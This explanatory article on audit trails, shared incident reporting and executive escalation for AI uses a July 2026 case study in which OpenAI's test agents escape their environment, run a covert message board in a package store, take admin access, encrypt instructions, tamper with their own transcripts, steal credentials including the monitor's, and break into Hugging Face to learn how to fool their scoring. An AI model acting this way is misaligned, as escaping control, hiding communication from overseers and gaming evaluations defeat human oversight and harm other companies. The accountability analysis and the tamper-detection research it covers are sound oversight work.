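# Audit trails, shared incident reporting and executive escalation paths in AI accountability

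## What the three mechanisms are and how they fit together

Accountability for AI systems means that someone can identify the people responsible for what a system did, question them, and attach consequences to their answers. Three mechanisms serve this purpose. An audit trail is a protected record of what a system did and what people decided about it. Shared incident reporting passes accounts of failures from the company where they happened to other companies and governments. An executive escalation path takes a technical finding up through a company to someone with the authority to act on it. Aircraft carried flight recorders, and aviation authorities collected incident reports, long before anyone proposed similar measures for AI.

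They are needed because a company often cannot establish basic facts about its own system after a harm. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes organisations that cannot work out which version of a model was running, what data had shaped it, who approved its release, or why anyone later changed it. In one example, an invented bank buys a large language model (a system trained to produce text) from a provider, trains it further on old customer-service transcripts, and puts it online to answer questions about mortgages. Months later, a loan officer passes on a complaint that a customer followed the assistant's advice and the bank's underwriters then judged the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version answered this customer, what instructions and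 settings were in force, who approved the rollout, and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. In many firms, this information is scattered across experiment-tracking software, configuration files and email threads, and nobody has put it in order.

Companies can also miss warnings or fail to act on them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had overlooked or not acted on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

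### Terms

A log is an automatic record of events in a system. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. For an AI system, these activities include receiving prompts, producing outputs, calling other software and accessing data. One line of the bank's log might show that at 14:02 a customer asked about fixed-rate mortgages and the assistant recommended a particular product.

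NIST's definition of an audit trail requires a record complete enough for someone to reconstruct the sequence of events that led to a result. For language models, Ojewale and colleagues add that the record must be tamper-evident, so that any later alteration shows, and must link technical events to human decisions, such as approvals and waivers (permissions to depart from a normal control). Even very large logs may not meet these requirements. The bank's trail would connect the 14:02 answer to a model version, that version to its test results, and the test results to the people who approved the release. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete trail gives the order of events without proving that one caused another.

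An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses similar wording, and the harms it lists are injury, damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of rights. A near miss is an event that did no harm but could easily have done so. The bank's case was a near miss if the underwriters stopped the loan before the customer had spent anything, and an incident if the customer had already lost a deposit on a house.

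Other definitions of an incident differ, and laws set their own limits on what counts. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents and call those that cause harm "harm events", while the OECD classes potential harm separately, as a hazard. Slides that NIST prepared for a May 2026 workshop sort incidents by the AI system's role, separating attacks on the system from harm caused by its misuse or malfunction.

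Three US agencies also use a category that does not depend on harm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, concerns AI agents, which are systems that take actions on their own in pursuit of a goal. The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that breach limits set by its operator. An agent causes one if it makes an unauthorised payment, or if it escapes its test environment, even if it touches nothing outside. The bank's assistant did not cause one if it only gave bad advice while doing its job. An agent that follows instructions planted by an attacker does not cause one either, because the agencies count those as instructions. Anyone comparing two tallies of AI incidents therefore has to check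 first what each compiler counted.

A developer builds a model or system, and a deployer puts one to use. The provider that sold the bank its model is a developer. The bank is a deployer, but it is also partly a developer because it trained the model further. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), allows for this overlap and concludes that both should be accountable. Developers make early decisions that nobody downstream can revisit, and they know things about a model that its buyers do not. Deployers choose the setting in which a system is used, and some dangers appear only in that setting. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Laws identify these companies by the computing power they use and sometimes by revenue.

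An escalation path is a rule that specifies which findings staff must pass up, to whom, how fast, and who must then decide. The bank might require that every complaint about unsuitable advice reach its chief risk officer within a day. A decision right is the authority, assigned to a named role, to approve, stop or resume an activity. At the bank, only the chief risk officer might be allowed to switch the assistant back on after a shutdown. A company needs both, because otherwise a warning may reach someone who has no power to stop the activity, or never reach the executive who does.

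### Where the proposals came from

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) brought the case for applying audit trails and incident sharing to AI to a wide audience. The report had 59 authors and grew out of a workshop in April 2019. Brundage and colleagues noted that more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders could not check whether any of them kept to these. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims instead, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can show to be more or less likely. They proposed ten mechanisms to support such claims, grouped under institutions, software and hardware, and set out a problem and a recommendation for each. OpenAI, some of whose staff co-wrote the report, said in its summary that it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms.

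Brundage and colleagues classed audit trails as a software mechanism. AI systems had no traceable logs of how they were defined, designed, built and run, so nobody could hold developers to later claims about what a system was like or what it had done. A regulator, for example, might want to trace the steps that led to a crash by a self-driving car. Brundage and colleagues recommended that standards bodies work with industry and academia on audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses. They pointed to flight data recorders and to IEC 61508, a safety standard used in nuclear power and other industries, and noted that AI had no equivalent. Developers could already produce records of code changes, training runs and model outputs, but there was no agreement on which of these to keep or in what form.

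Brundage and colleagues listed incident sharing under institutions and identified a problem of incentives. A company that publishes its own failure bears the embarrassment alone, while everyone who reads about it benefits, so companies mostly publish successes. The report recommended that developers share more incidents, including through common channels. These would need a neutral third party, bound by a non-disclosure agreement, to collect private accounts and remove the company's identity. They would also need someone to run a secure database and researchers to search it for patterns. Brundage and colleagues conceded that such a scheme could not show that a company had shared everything or ensure that anyone dealt with the incidents.

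Executive escalation is not among the ten. The closest match is a passage on how employees can spot unsafe practices if they know what their company is building, feel able to speak up, and have managers who take their concerns seriously. A footnote cites revelations about engineering and management at Boeing. The passage does not name an executive, set a deadline or require anyone to make a decision.

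Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) repeated the case for the seven institutional and software mechanisms in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, published in *Science*, but left out hardware. They gave audit trails the more specific purpose of making external audits possible, and treated incident sharing as a collective action problem. A developer has little reason to disclose its failures, and even less if it cannot trust its competitors to disclose theirs. Regulation could solve this by requiring disclosure, and until then developers might report anonymously to a trusted third party.

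Avin and colleagues also wrote that a failed audit must carry "meaningful consequences", which neither a record nor a report supplies by itself. When Gizmodo asked why the findings should make developers change, Avin answered that exposure had previously led to lawsuits and to companies withdrawing or revising systems. Avin granted that sharing information does not always create the right incentives, but held that other pressures cannot work without it. Both papers base their arguments largely on the experience of other industries, and neither measured whether the mechanisms reduce harm in AI. The papers are now of historical interest, since laws and company rules have come to cover much of what they found missing.

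### How the mechanisms depend on each other

The quality of an incident report depends on the records behind it. In their second illustration, Ojewale and colleagues imagine a hospital network whose doctors use an AI assistant to draft notes after each visit. After some months, the patient safety office notices a cluster of late follow-ups on abnormal test results, many of them in cases where the doctor had used the assistant. The office needs to know which version was active, which templates it used, when anyone changed them, and how often doctors accepted drafts almost unedited. The vendor holds some of this evidence. Without this evidence, the office could tell a regulator or another hospital only that follow-ups were late and that an AI system was in use at the time.

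Suppose the office finds a pattern and tells a middle manager, who does nothing. The chief executive can then truthfully say they never heard about it, and nobody has decided whether to suspend the assistant. Executives can answer only for what reaches them, so an escalation path requires the office to send such findings to them. The audit trail shows afterwards whether it did. Ojewale and colleagues want the trail to include when someone detected the problem, who assessed it, what evidence they looked at and what they decided, so escalation adds to the records as well as drawing on them.

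Sharing helps in the other direction, because a report from one hospital gives others a reason to search records they would otherwise not check. A vendor that hears from several hospitals may recognise a fault that each of them had attributed to overworked doctors. NTIA asks for this kind of two-way exchange, in which developers tell deployers what a system is for, and deployers tell developers how they have altered it and what effects it has had.

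Guidance from three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, treats the whole sequence as one process, with ten practices in five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover, report). Before an incident occurs, a company decides how it will score severity. Any escalation rule needs such a score so that staff know which incidents to pass up. The company collects and keeps evidence during the response stage. It informs affected parties, the government and the public in the last stage, and would have little to report if it had skipped the earlier ones. The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, so they would be at most marginally relevant to the hospital.

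### Learning and answerability

People want two things from these mechanisms. They want to learn from a failure so that it does not happen again, there or anywhere else, and they want answerability, so that someone bears the consequences of the failure that did happen. The hospital's audit trail might, for example, contain a waiver that let doctors use the assistant before its testing was complete. Someone who wants to learn from the case will ask why the testing ran late and what would have prevented the delay. They hardly need the name on the waiver, which is the main thing someone seeking answerability would look for.

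The two aims conflict in the design of a reporting system. Wei and Heim, who call the second aim accountability, reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and found that systems built to serve both aims are rare. A regulator that invites companies to report their own mistakes voluntarily, but also fines them for mistakes, should expect few reports. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems, perhaps a voluntary one for learning and another through which citizens' complaints can trigger audits.

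NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, makes a similar division. It describes information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for collective learning and prevention, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated government body. These categories match learning and answerability only loosely, since a government can also learn from the notices it receives.

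The choice of aim also affects what investigators look for. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to how companies have described the July 2026 incident. They warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour and neglect managers' decisions may end up building the company's defence for it. A thorough root-cause analysis examines the technical and organisational conditions behind a failure as well as the immediate failure itself. It would therefore cover the managers' decisions too, but it could still end with a list of repairs and no one held to account.

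There are five main views on where to put the effort. Advocates of audit trails hold that records come first, because nobody can assign responsibility for events that left no trace. Those who favour confidential sharing between organisations think companies will be candid about their failures only if candour does not hurt them. Supporters of a legal duty to report to government expect companies to withhold their worst incidents if reporting is voluntary. Others think little changes inside a company until serious findings have to reach a named executive, who must decide what to do and answer for the decision. Sceptics reply that all of these measures document harm without preventing it.

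## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Supporters of all five views can find evidence in the July 2026 incident, because several parties have published detailed accounts of it. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit software flaws, to measure how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. During the test, agents running on those models left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI now sells, and a research prototype it did not intend to release. OpenAI ran both without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody told the agents to attack another company, so the case fits the US agencies' definition of a control incident.

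### Warnings inside OpenAI

The warnings go back to training runs in May. On 8 May, an agent without internet access received a task that depended on online files. While looking for a workaround, it wrote a file to an internal store of software packages. Within a week, other agents were leaving notes for each other in the store, which became an improvised message board. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says an internal team noticed an agent using the board around 26 May, and also noticed internet access that the rules did not allow. The report does not say whom the team told, if anyone.

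On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before, but responders found evidence of this only after a second alert.

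That alert came on 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded the store and made it stop working late the previous day. This time responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had taken control of the store. They shut it down, preserved its data and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July, OpenAI had a rebuilt store running and had reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt store.

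OpenAI writes that, at the time of the second alert, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders" responsible for incident detection and response. Yet responders had identified the board eight days before that alert, and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI repaired the flaw it had found, then restarted tests with agents that were likely to look for other flaws. Its report does not name the person who approved the restart or describe the evidence that person had seen.

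### How the companies found they had the same incident

The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI still did not know that its agents were involved. Its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test, according to Forlini's (2026) Fortune article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

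Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but did not know which model had powered it. It had reported the matter to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. When staff submitted more than 17,000 recorded events to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Staff instead used GLM-5.2, an openly available model that they could run on the company's own computers.

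OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own web logs already showed that on 26 May its agents had written files to Hugging Face, using credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion, but searching those logs on 17 July would have given it a reason to ask Hugging Face whether OpenAI's agents were involved.

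At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving accounts and permissions in the package store. Responders linked it to an ExploitGym run, and at 17:37 they began stopping the active runs. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool. This attack on OpenAI's systems was separate from the intrusion into Hugging Face, and responders at first saw no sign that the two were related.

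On 20 July, the companies linked the agents' activity to the intrusion that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July. OpenAI's investigators had found that the agents stored files in an outside account, which belonged to a user of a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The files preserved from this account included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion, and that its investigation had found the same account and the hostname (the network name) of OpenAI's package store.

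The hostname pointed to OpenAI's own systems, and the account linked the files OpenAI held to the activity Hugging Face had seen. Shared credentials alone could have meant that two attackers had found the same leak. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and noted how odd it was that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking for help revoking credentials. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname, so it is unclear whether the match could have been made sooner. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

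### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July. Its summary covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups, from 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. A daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts 7,677 of those actions on 11 July. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the summary at length.

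Much of the evidence came from outside Hugging Face. The agents had taken over a computing environment that a third party rented from a cloud provider and used it as a base for the attack. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from that base and compared them with the company's own. The agents had encrypted many of their instructions, but staff deciphered most of these with help from GLM-5.2. Without the logs from the base, Hugging Face would have known much less about how the agents directed the attack.

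The reconstruction also helped show the extent of the damage. According to Hugging Face, the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, whose names and files suggest a connection to the cyber tests. The only other customer records they read were operational records from its dataset search service.

Hugging Face's account of the incident relied on OpenAI's 21 July announcement for how the agents had left the test environment, and supplied the detail of what happened afterwards. On 28 July, Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that OpenAI had still not fully explained the escape.

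The two companies' accounts still differed after OpenAI published its full report. Hugging Face wrote of "the agent", while OpenAI described many agents running on two models. Hugging Face's timeline begins on 9 July, with activity on the rented base. OpenAI's begins on 8 July, when agents regained internet access, and dates the first breach of Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July. These differences arose mostly because each company saw the incident from its own side. The companies did not contradict each other on the main sequence of events, but someone with only one account would misjudge when the incident began and how many agents took part.

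### OpenAI's report of 26 August

OpenAI's 37-page report covers events from the first signs in spring to the clean-up in late July. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate its main findings. OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to impossible tasks, models trained to persist, and messages from other agents that drew agents away from their assignments. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded similar shortcuts.

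These findings explain the agents' conduct better than they explain OpenAI's. OpenAI says the report concentrates on technical lessons and that the company is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Forlini pointed out that the report also did not include the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents, any code, or any of the agents' actual messages, some of which staff had shown at Black Hat.

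OpenAI has since widened its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. It had previously concentrated this monitoring on internal coding work and given less attention to research tests. OpenAI estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it expanded that system after it knew what had gone wrong.

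OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

Other changes were still plans in August. OpenAI said it would define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, how severe each one is, and which teams must join the response. It also said it would clarify decision rights, including who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify other companies or approve a restart. The report does not assign these rights to particular roles. It says an internal group of safety leaders and a board committee oversee the work, but does not specify who would have taken the 7 July decision under the new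 rules.

### Two outside inquiries

Also on 26 August, two independent AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate study, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It addressed seven questions agreed with OpenAI, on the models, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration between agents, and the influence of the test itself. OpenAI set the study period as 26 June to 13 July, which included both early alerts for which OpenAI gives dates, but almost all the material the researchers saw dated from 7 July or later. They had only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the package store on 6 July, and no message board activity from the ten days before the rebuild, so they could establish little about what the agents had done before the early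 alerts. The study did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards or of OpenAI's own investigation, so the researchers had no remit to judge how staff had handled the alerts.

The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they reported gaps in the data, the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the prototype that had driven the attack. METR took no fee, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the study. The researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions,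 except where they say otherwise.

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that took part in the attack. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test answers, and OpenAI's report likewise describes a search for solutions. But the agents' reasoning showed that within hours they had found a way to generate the answer to any task. They held back from using it because they assumed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

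Hugging Face had a detailed record of the agents' commands, so it could establish what they did but had to guess why. The transcripts gave better evidence of the agents' reasons but were not fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, about 7 percent, agents had altered the record of some of their own actions. One transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". The researchers found only small, obvious experiments of this kind but could not rule out subtler ones.

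OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless the two accounts refer to different logs. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no remit to check its claims.

Because there was so much material, the researchers delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the perspective of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. They did not see it lie, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

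A second group investigated without access to either company's internal records. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, began when the founders of the startup Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried in June to use their product. They searched for public traces of the agents' activity and, with several other researchers, decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code that the agents had left in web links. Hugging Face confirmed that these matched material from its own investigation, but it had not known of this list of links. The links had stayed public for more than two months and contained Hugging Face credentials, which the company had revoked in July.

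### What each mechanism did

Investigators used logs to date many of the agents' actions to the minute, including actions that nobody had noticed at the time. However, Wijk and colleagues could not find out why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped simultaneously around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message archive but could not rule it out, because OpenAI copied the archive only on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that held it.

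The published record of human decisions is much less detailed. It does not show who advised against stopping the run on 27 June, what they knew about earlier sightings, or who allowed testing to resume. OpenAI may have this information internally, but its published account is not an audit trail in Ojewale and colleagues' sense, because it does not link the technical events to the people who made decisions about them.

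The companies solved the case by sharing information, although nobody had set out to compare incidents. They brought the evidence together when they were in contact about credentials on 20 July, after an earlier contact on 17 July had failed to do so. The lessons then spread quickly. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that it published its findings "because the technique matters more than the incident". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) on the same day as Hugging Face's timeline, after hundreds of corporate security chiefs had reviewed it.

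Public databases covered the incident less well. OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, attributes the intrusion to trials of a new mode of OpenAI's coding product, a claim that neither company's account supports. It also describes disruption at Hugging Face, but explains its classification by stating that no harm or incident has occurred. Hugging Face reported the incident to law enforcement, while OpenAI's report mentions no notice to any authority, required or voluntary.

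Escalation failed before the intrusion. The 27 June alert reached people who understood much of what was happening, but the leaders responsible for the response did not learn what they knew. OpenAI does not say whether any rule required the on-call staff to inform someone more senior, or whether they could have stopped the run on their own authority. The agents did not raise the alarm either, a finding that Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) lists under the heading "Nobody told the humans". Executives received regular reports once OpenAI had identified the scope of the activity, but by then the agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems for about a week.

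## The case for audit trails: no accountability without records

People who put audit trails first argue that every question about responsibility is about the past, and that nobody can answer it unless the facts were recorded at the time. Suppose the bank's underwriters blame its mortgage assistant for a bad recommendation. The vendor replies that the bank changed the assistant's instructions, and the bank's engineers say the risk committee approved the change. Without records, a regulator has to decide whom to believe among people all of whom have something to lose.

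Running the assistant again would not settle the matter, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and by the time of the complaint the bank may have replaced the model, its instructions or the product list it used. Memories also fade, and people remember their own conduct favorably. A record made on the day is better evidence, largely because its author did not yet know which version of events would suit them.

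The argument for audit trails is strong largely because records must be made as events happen. After a scandal, a parliament can pass a reporting law and a board can quickly appoint a responsible executive, but neither can produce a log that nobody kept. Outsiders still do not know who approved the restart of testing in the July 2026 incident.

Ojewale and colleagues find that developers' existing documentation does not provide all the records needed for accountability. A model card, a short published description of a model, covers it at only one point in time. Experiment-tracking software records every training run but often omits who approved a change and why.

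"No accountability without records" is slightly too strong. A law could make the bank compensate the customer for bad advice regardless of who had approved what. But the customer would still have to show that the assistant gave the advice, and the bank would not learn what to fix.

### What a full trail holds

Ojewale and colleagues list what to record at each stage of a model's life, from its training data to its daily use. The table applies their scheme to the bank and adds tool calls and permissions, which matter when a system can take actions as well as answer questions.

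| Layer | What the trail records | What the bank could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Data and training | Source, licence, filtering and version of each dataset; code, settings and results of each training run | Whether the old transcripts contained advice about withdrawn products |
| Versions and evaluations | An identifier and checksum for each version; what testers tried, on which data, and the limitations they found | Whether anyone tested advice to customers on low incomes |
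| Approvals and waivers | Who decided, for what reason, for which version and under what conditions | Who allowed the release, and whether they knew of failed tests |
| Deployment | The version live in each channel, its instructions and settings, its filters, and who could withdraw it | Whether this customer was part of a limited trial |
| Run time | Prompts and outputs, tool calls, permissions, triggered filters and reported incidents | What the assistant told the customer, and which product data it used |

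Ordinary logging tools mostly don't record the approvals and waivers. Ojewale and colleagues define three types of event for human decisions: an approval, a risk waiver, and an attestation, in which someone vouches for a fact such as a dataset's licence. Each event records who made the decision, their reasons, the model or dataset concerned, and where to find supporting documents. A waiver also has limits. For example, the bank's head of lending might waive a second round of tests for version 7 until 1 April, for existing customers only. If the assistant was advising new customers in May, the trail would show that the bank had exceeded the waiver.

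Agents need more detailed log entries, because the harm often depends on an action's details. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has none covering that recipient and attachment. The click shows only that someone using that account pressed a button. Zhao also notes that a draft internet standard for agent identity requires logs to include the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient, so a log that met only this minimum could show that the agent had sent an email without showing to whom.

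Ojewale and colleagues propose an architecture with three parts. Small pieces of software, called emitters, sit inside the existing training, release and monitoring tools and produce an entry whenever something relevant happens. A store keeps the entries in order and accepts only additions. Auditors get tools to search the entries, compare versions and export evidence. Every entry has the same core fields, including the time, the person or system responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An investigator can therefore find every entry about one version, whichever tool recorded it. An industry can add its own rules, for example that no deployment entry may appear without an earlier approval. Software can then flag a missing approval on the day of the release.

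Ojewale and colleagues also built a small open-source version in Python. It records training runs made with Hugging Face's software, logs requests to a running model, and lets staff who do not write code enter approvals, waivers and attestations from the command line. They conclude that the extra effort is modest, but they report no measurements of speed or storage and did not test whether a trail helps investigators. Their sample entry registers a set of film reviews with the version given as "latest" and the licence as "unknown". The entry would pass every integrity check, but a year later nobody could tell from it which version of the data the developers had used.

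### Making alterations visible

The store has to reveal any later change to its entries. The usual method uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Ojewale and colleagues use the standard function SHA-256, whose hashes are usually written as 64 characters.

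In a hash chain, the hash of each record also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)

Here r_i is the record at position i, H is the hash function, and the two bars join the texts end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed value. Suppose the bank's trail has three records, and someone later rewrites the second to say that the head of lending confirmed a successful retest. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

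| Record | Original text | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: 9 of 200 test answers unsuitable | 4c1a | 4c1a |
| 2 | 5 March: head of lending waives retest | 9e07 | 71f2 |
| 3 | 6 March: version 7 goes live | b35d | d80c |

If the forger changes only the text, an auditor who recomputes the second hash gets 71f2, while the trail still contains 9e07. If the forger also replaces 9e07 with 71f2, the third hash no longer matches, because it depended on 9e07. But a forger who controls the whole store can recompute the third hash too, which produces a consistent chain of 4c1a, 71f2, d80c. Only someone who already holds the original final hash, b35d, can tell that the bank has altered the record.

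That person must be outside the bank's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes that a log run by the operator still requires outsiders to trust the operator. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, concedes that only an external copy of the last hash can expose a complete rewrite. That copy is also needed to detect records deleted from the end of the log. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain shows whether anyone has cut it short, but if the forger deletes the last record, from 6 March, the two that remain still verify.

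An auditor, a regulator or a public timestamping service could hold the hash without learning anything about the records from it. The bank would have to deposit a new hash often, since it could rewrite anything added after the last deposit undetected. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out tampering with the agents' message archive. With hourly hashes held elsewhere, they could have checked whether anyone had altered the messages after each deposit.

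To prove a single early record in a chain, the bank would have to hand over every later record as well, because they connect it to the final hash. A Merkle tree avoids this. The computer hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash remains. An outsider holds that last hash, which is called the root.

With four records, the bank can prove that the third is in the tree by supplying that record, the hash of the fourth, and the combined hash of the first two. The outsider hashes the third record, joins the result with the hash of the fourth and hashes again, then joins that result with the combined hash of the first two and hashes once more. If the final hash matches the root, the record was in the tree when the bank deposited the root. Each doubling of the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so proving that one record is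 among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The bank could show a court one customer's conversation without disclosing anyone else's. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) mentions ProofTrail, an existing project that provides such proofs for agents' tool calls.

### Records that were false or incomplete from the start

A hash protects whatever the writer recorded, even if it is false. The harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, usually writes the record of what the agent did. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding a hash chain to a coding harness and making the harness falsify its own records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

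Harnesses also lose information when no one interferes with them. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness. When the model requested several actions at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, replies were missing from 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, and the records showed no sign of a gap. The researchers also had an AI model examine the code of 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

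Careful reading is a poor substitute for an audit trail. Dai and colleagues made one change in each of 115 records and asked people and AI models to spot the altered copies. The model that best distinguished altered records from clean ones flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the clean ones.

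Zhao gives a short proof that no amount of scrutiny of the agent's own log would be enough. The proof compares two versions of March. In one, the firm's agent sends three approved emails. In the other, it also sends a fourth without approval and leaves it out of its log. The two logs are identical, so nobody who reads only the log can tell which version happened. A single proven violation can refute the firm's claim that it approves every email, but to support the claim, the firm needs evidence from a source that neither the agent nor its team controls. A mail gateway that every message must pass through could supply that evidence.

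Dai and colleagues tested a separate ledger, kept outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. In one set of runs, whose rules they had fixed in advance, comparing the ledger with the harness's record exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The architecture in *HANSARD* (2026) numbers every entry on each monitored channel in sequence, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap. It does not protect against an agent that finds an unmonitored route, as OpenAI's agents did when they used a package store as a message board.

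These results make a strong case for a second writer, but Zhao's proof treats a gateway run by another team at the same company as independent. That protects the firm from a faulty agent or a careless engineer, but not the public from a firm whose management wants the evidence gone. In the July incident, the second writer was a separate company, because Hugging Face kept its own logs of what OpenAI's agents did on its servers. Most harms will not involve two companies that both keep good logs, so regulators will have to decide who bears the uncertainty when a record is missing. Zhao would report a lost log as a failing in its own right, but would not treat it as proof that the firm broke its policy. Under that rule, a company that expects its records to reveal a violation might do better by losing them, unless the penalty for the loss is large.

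### What EU law requires

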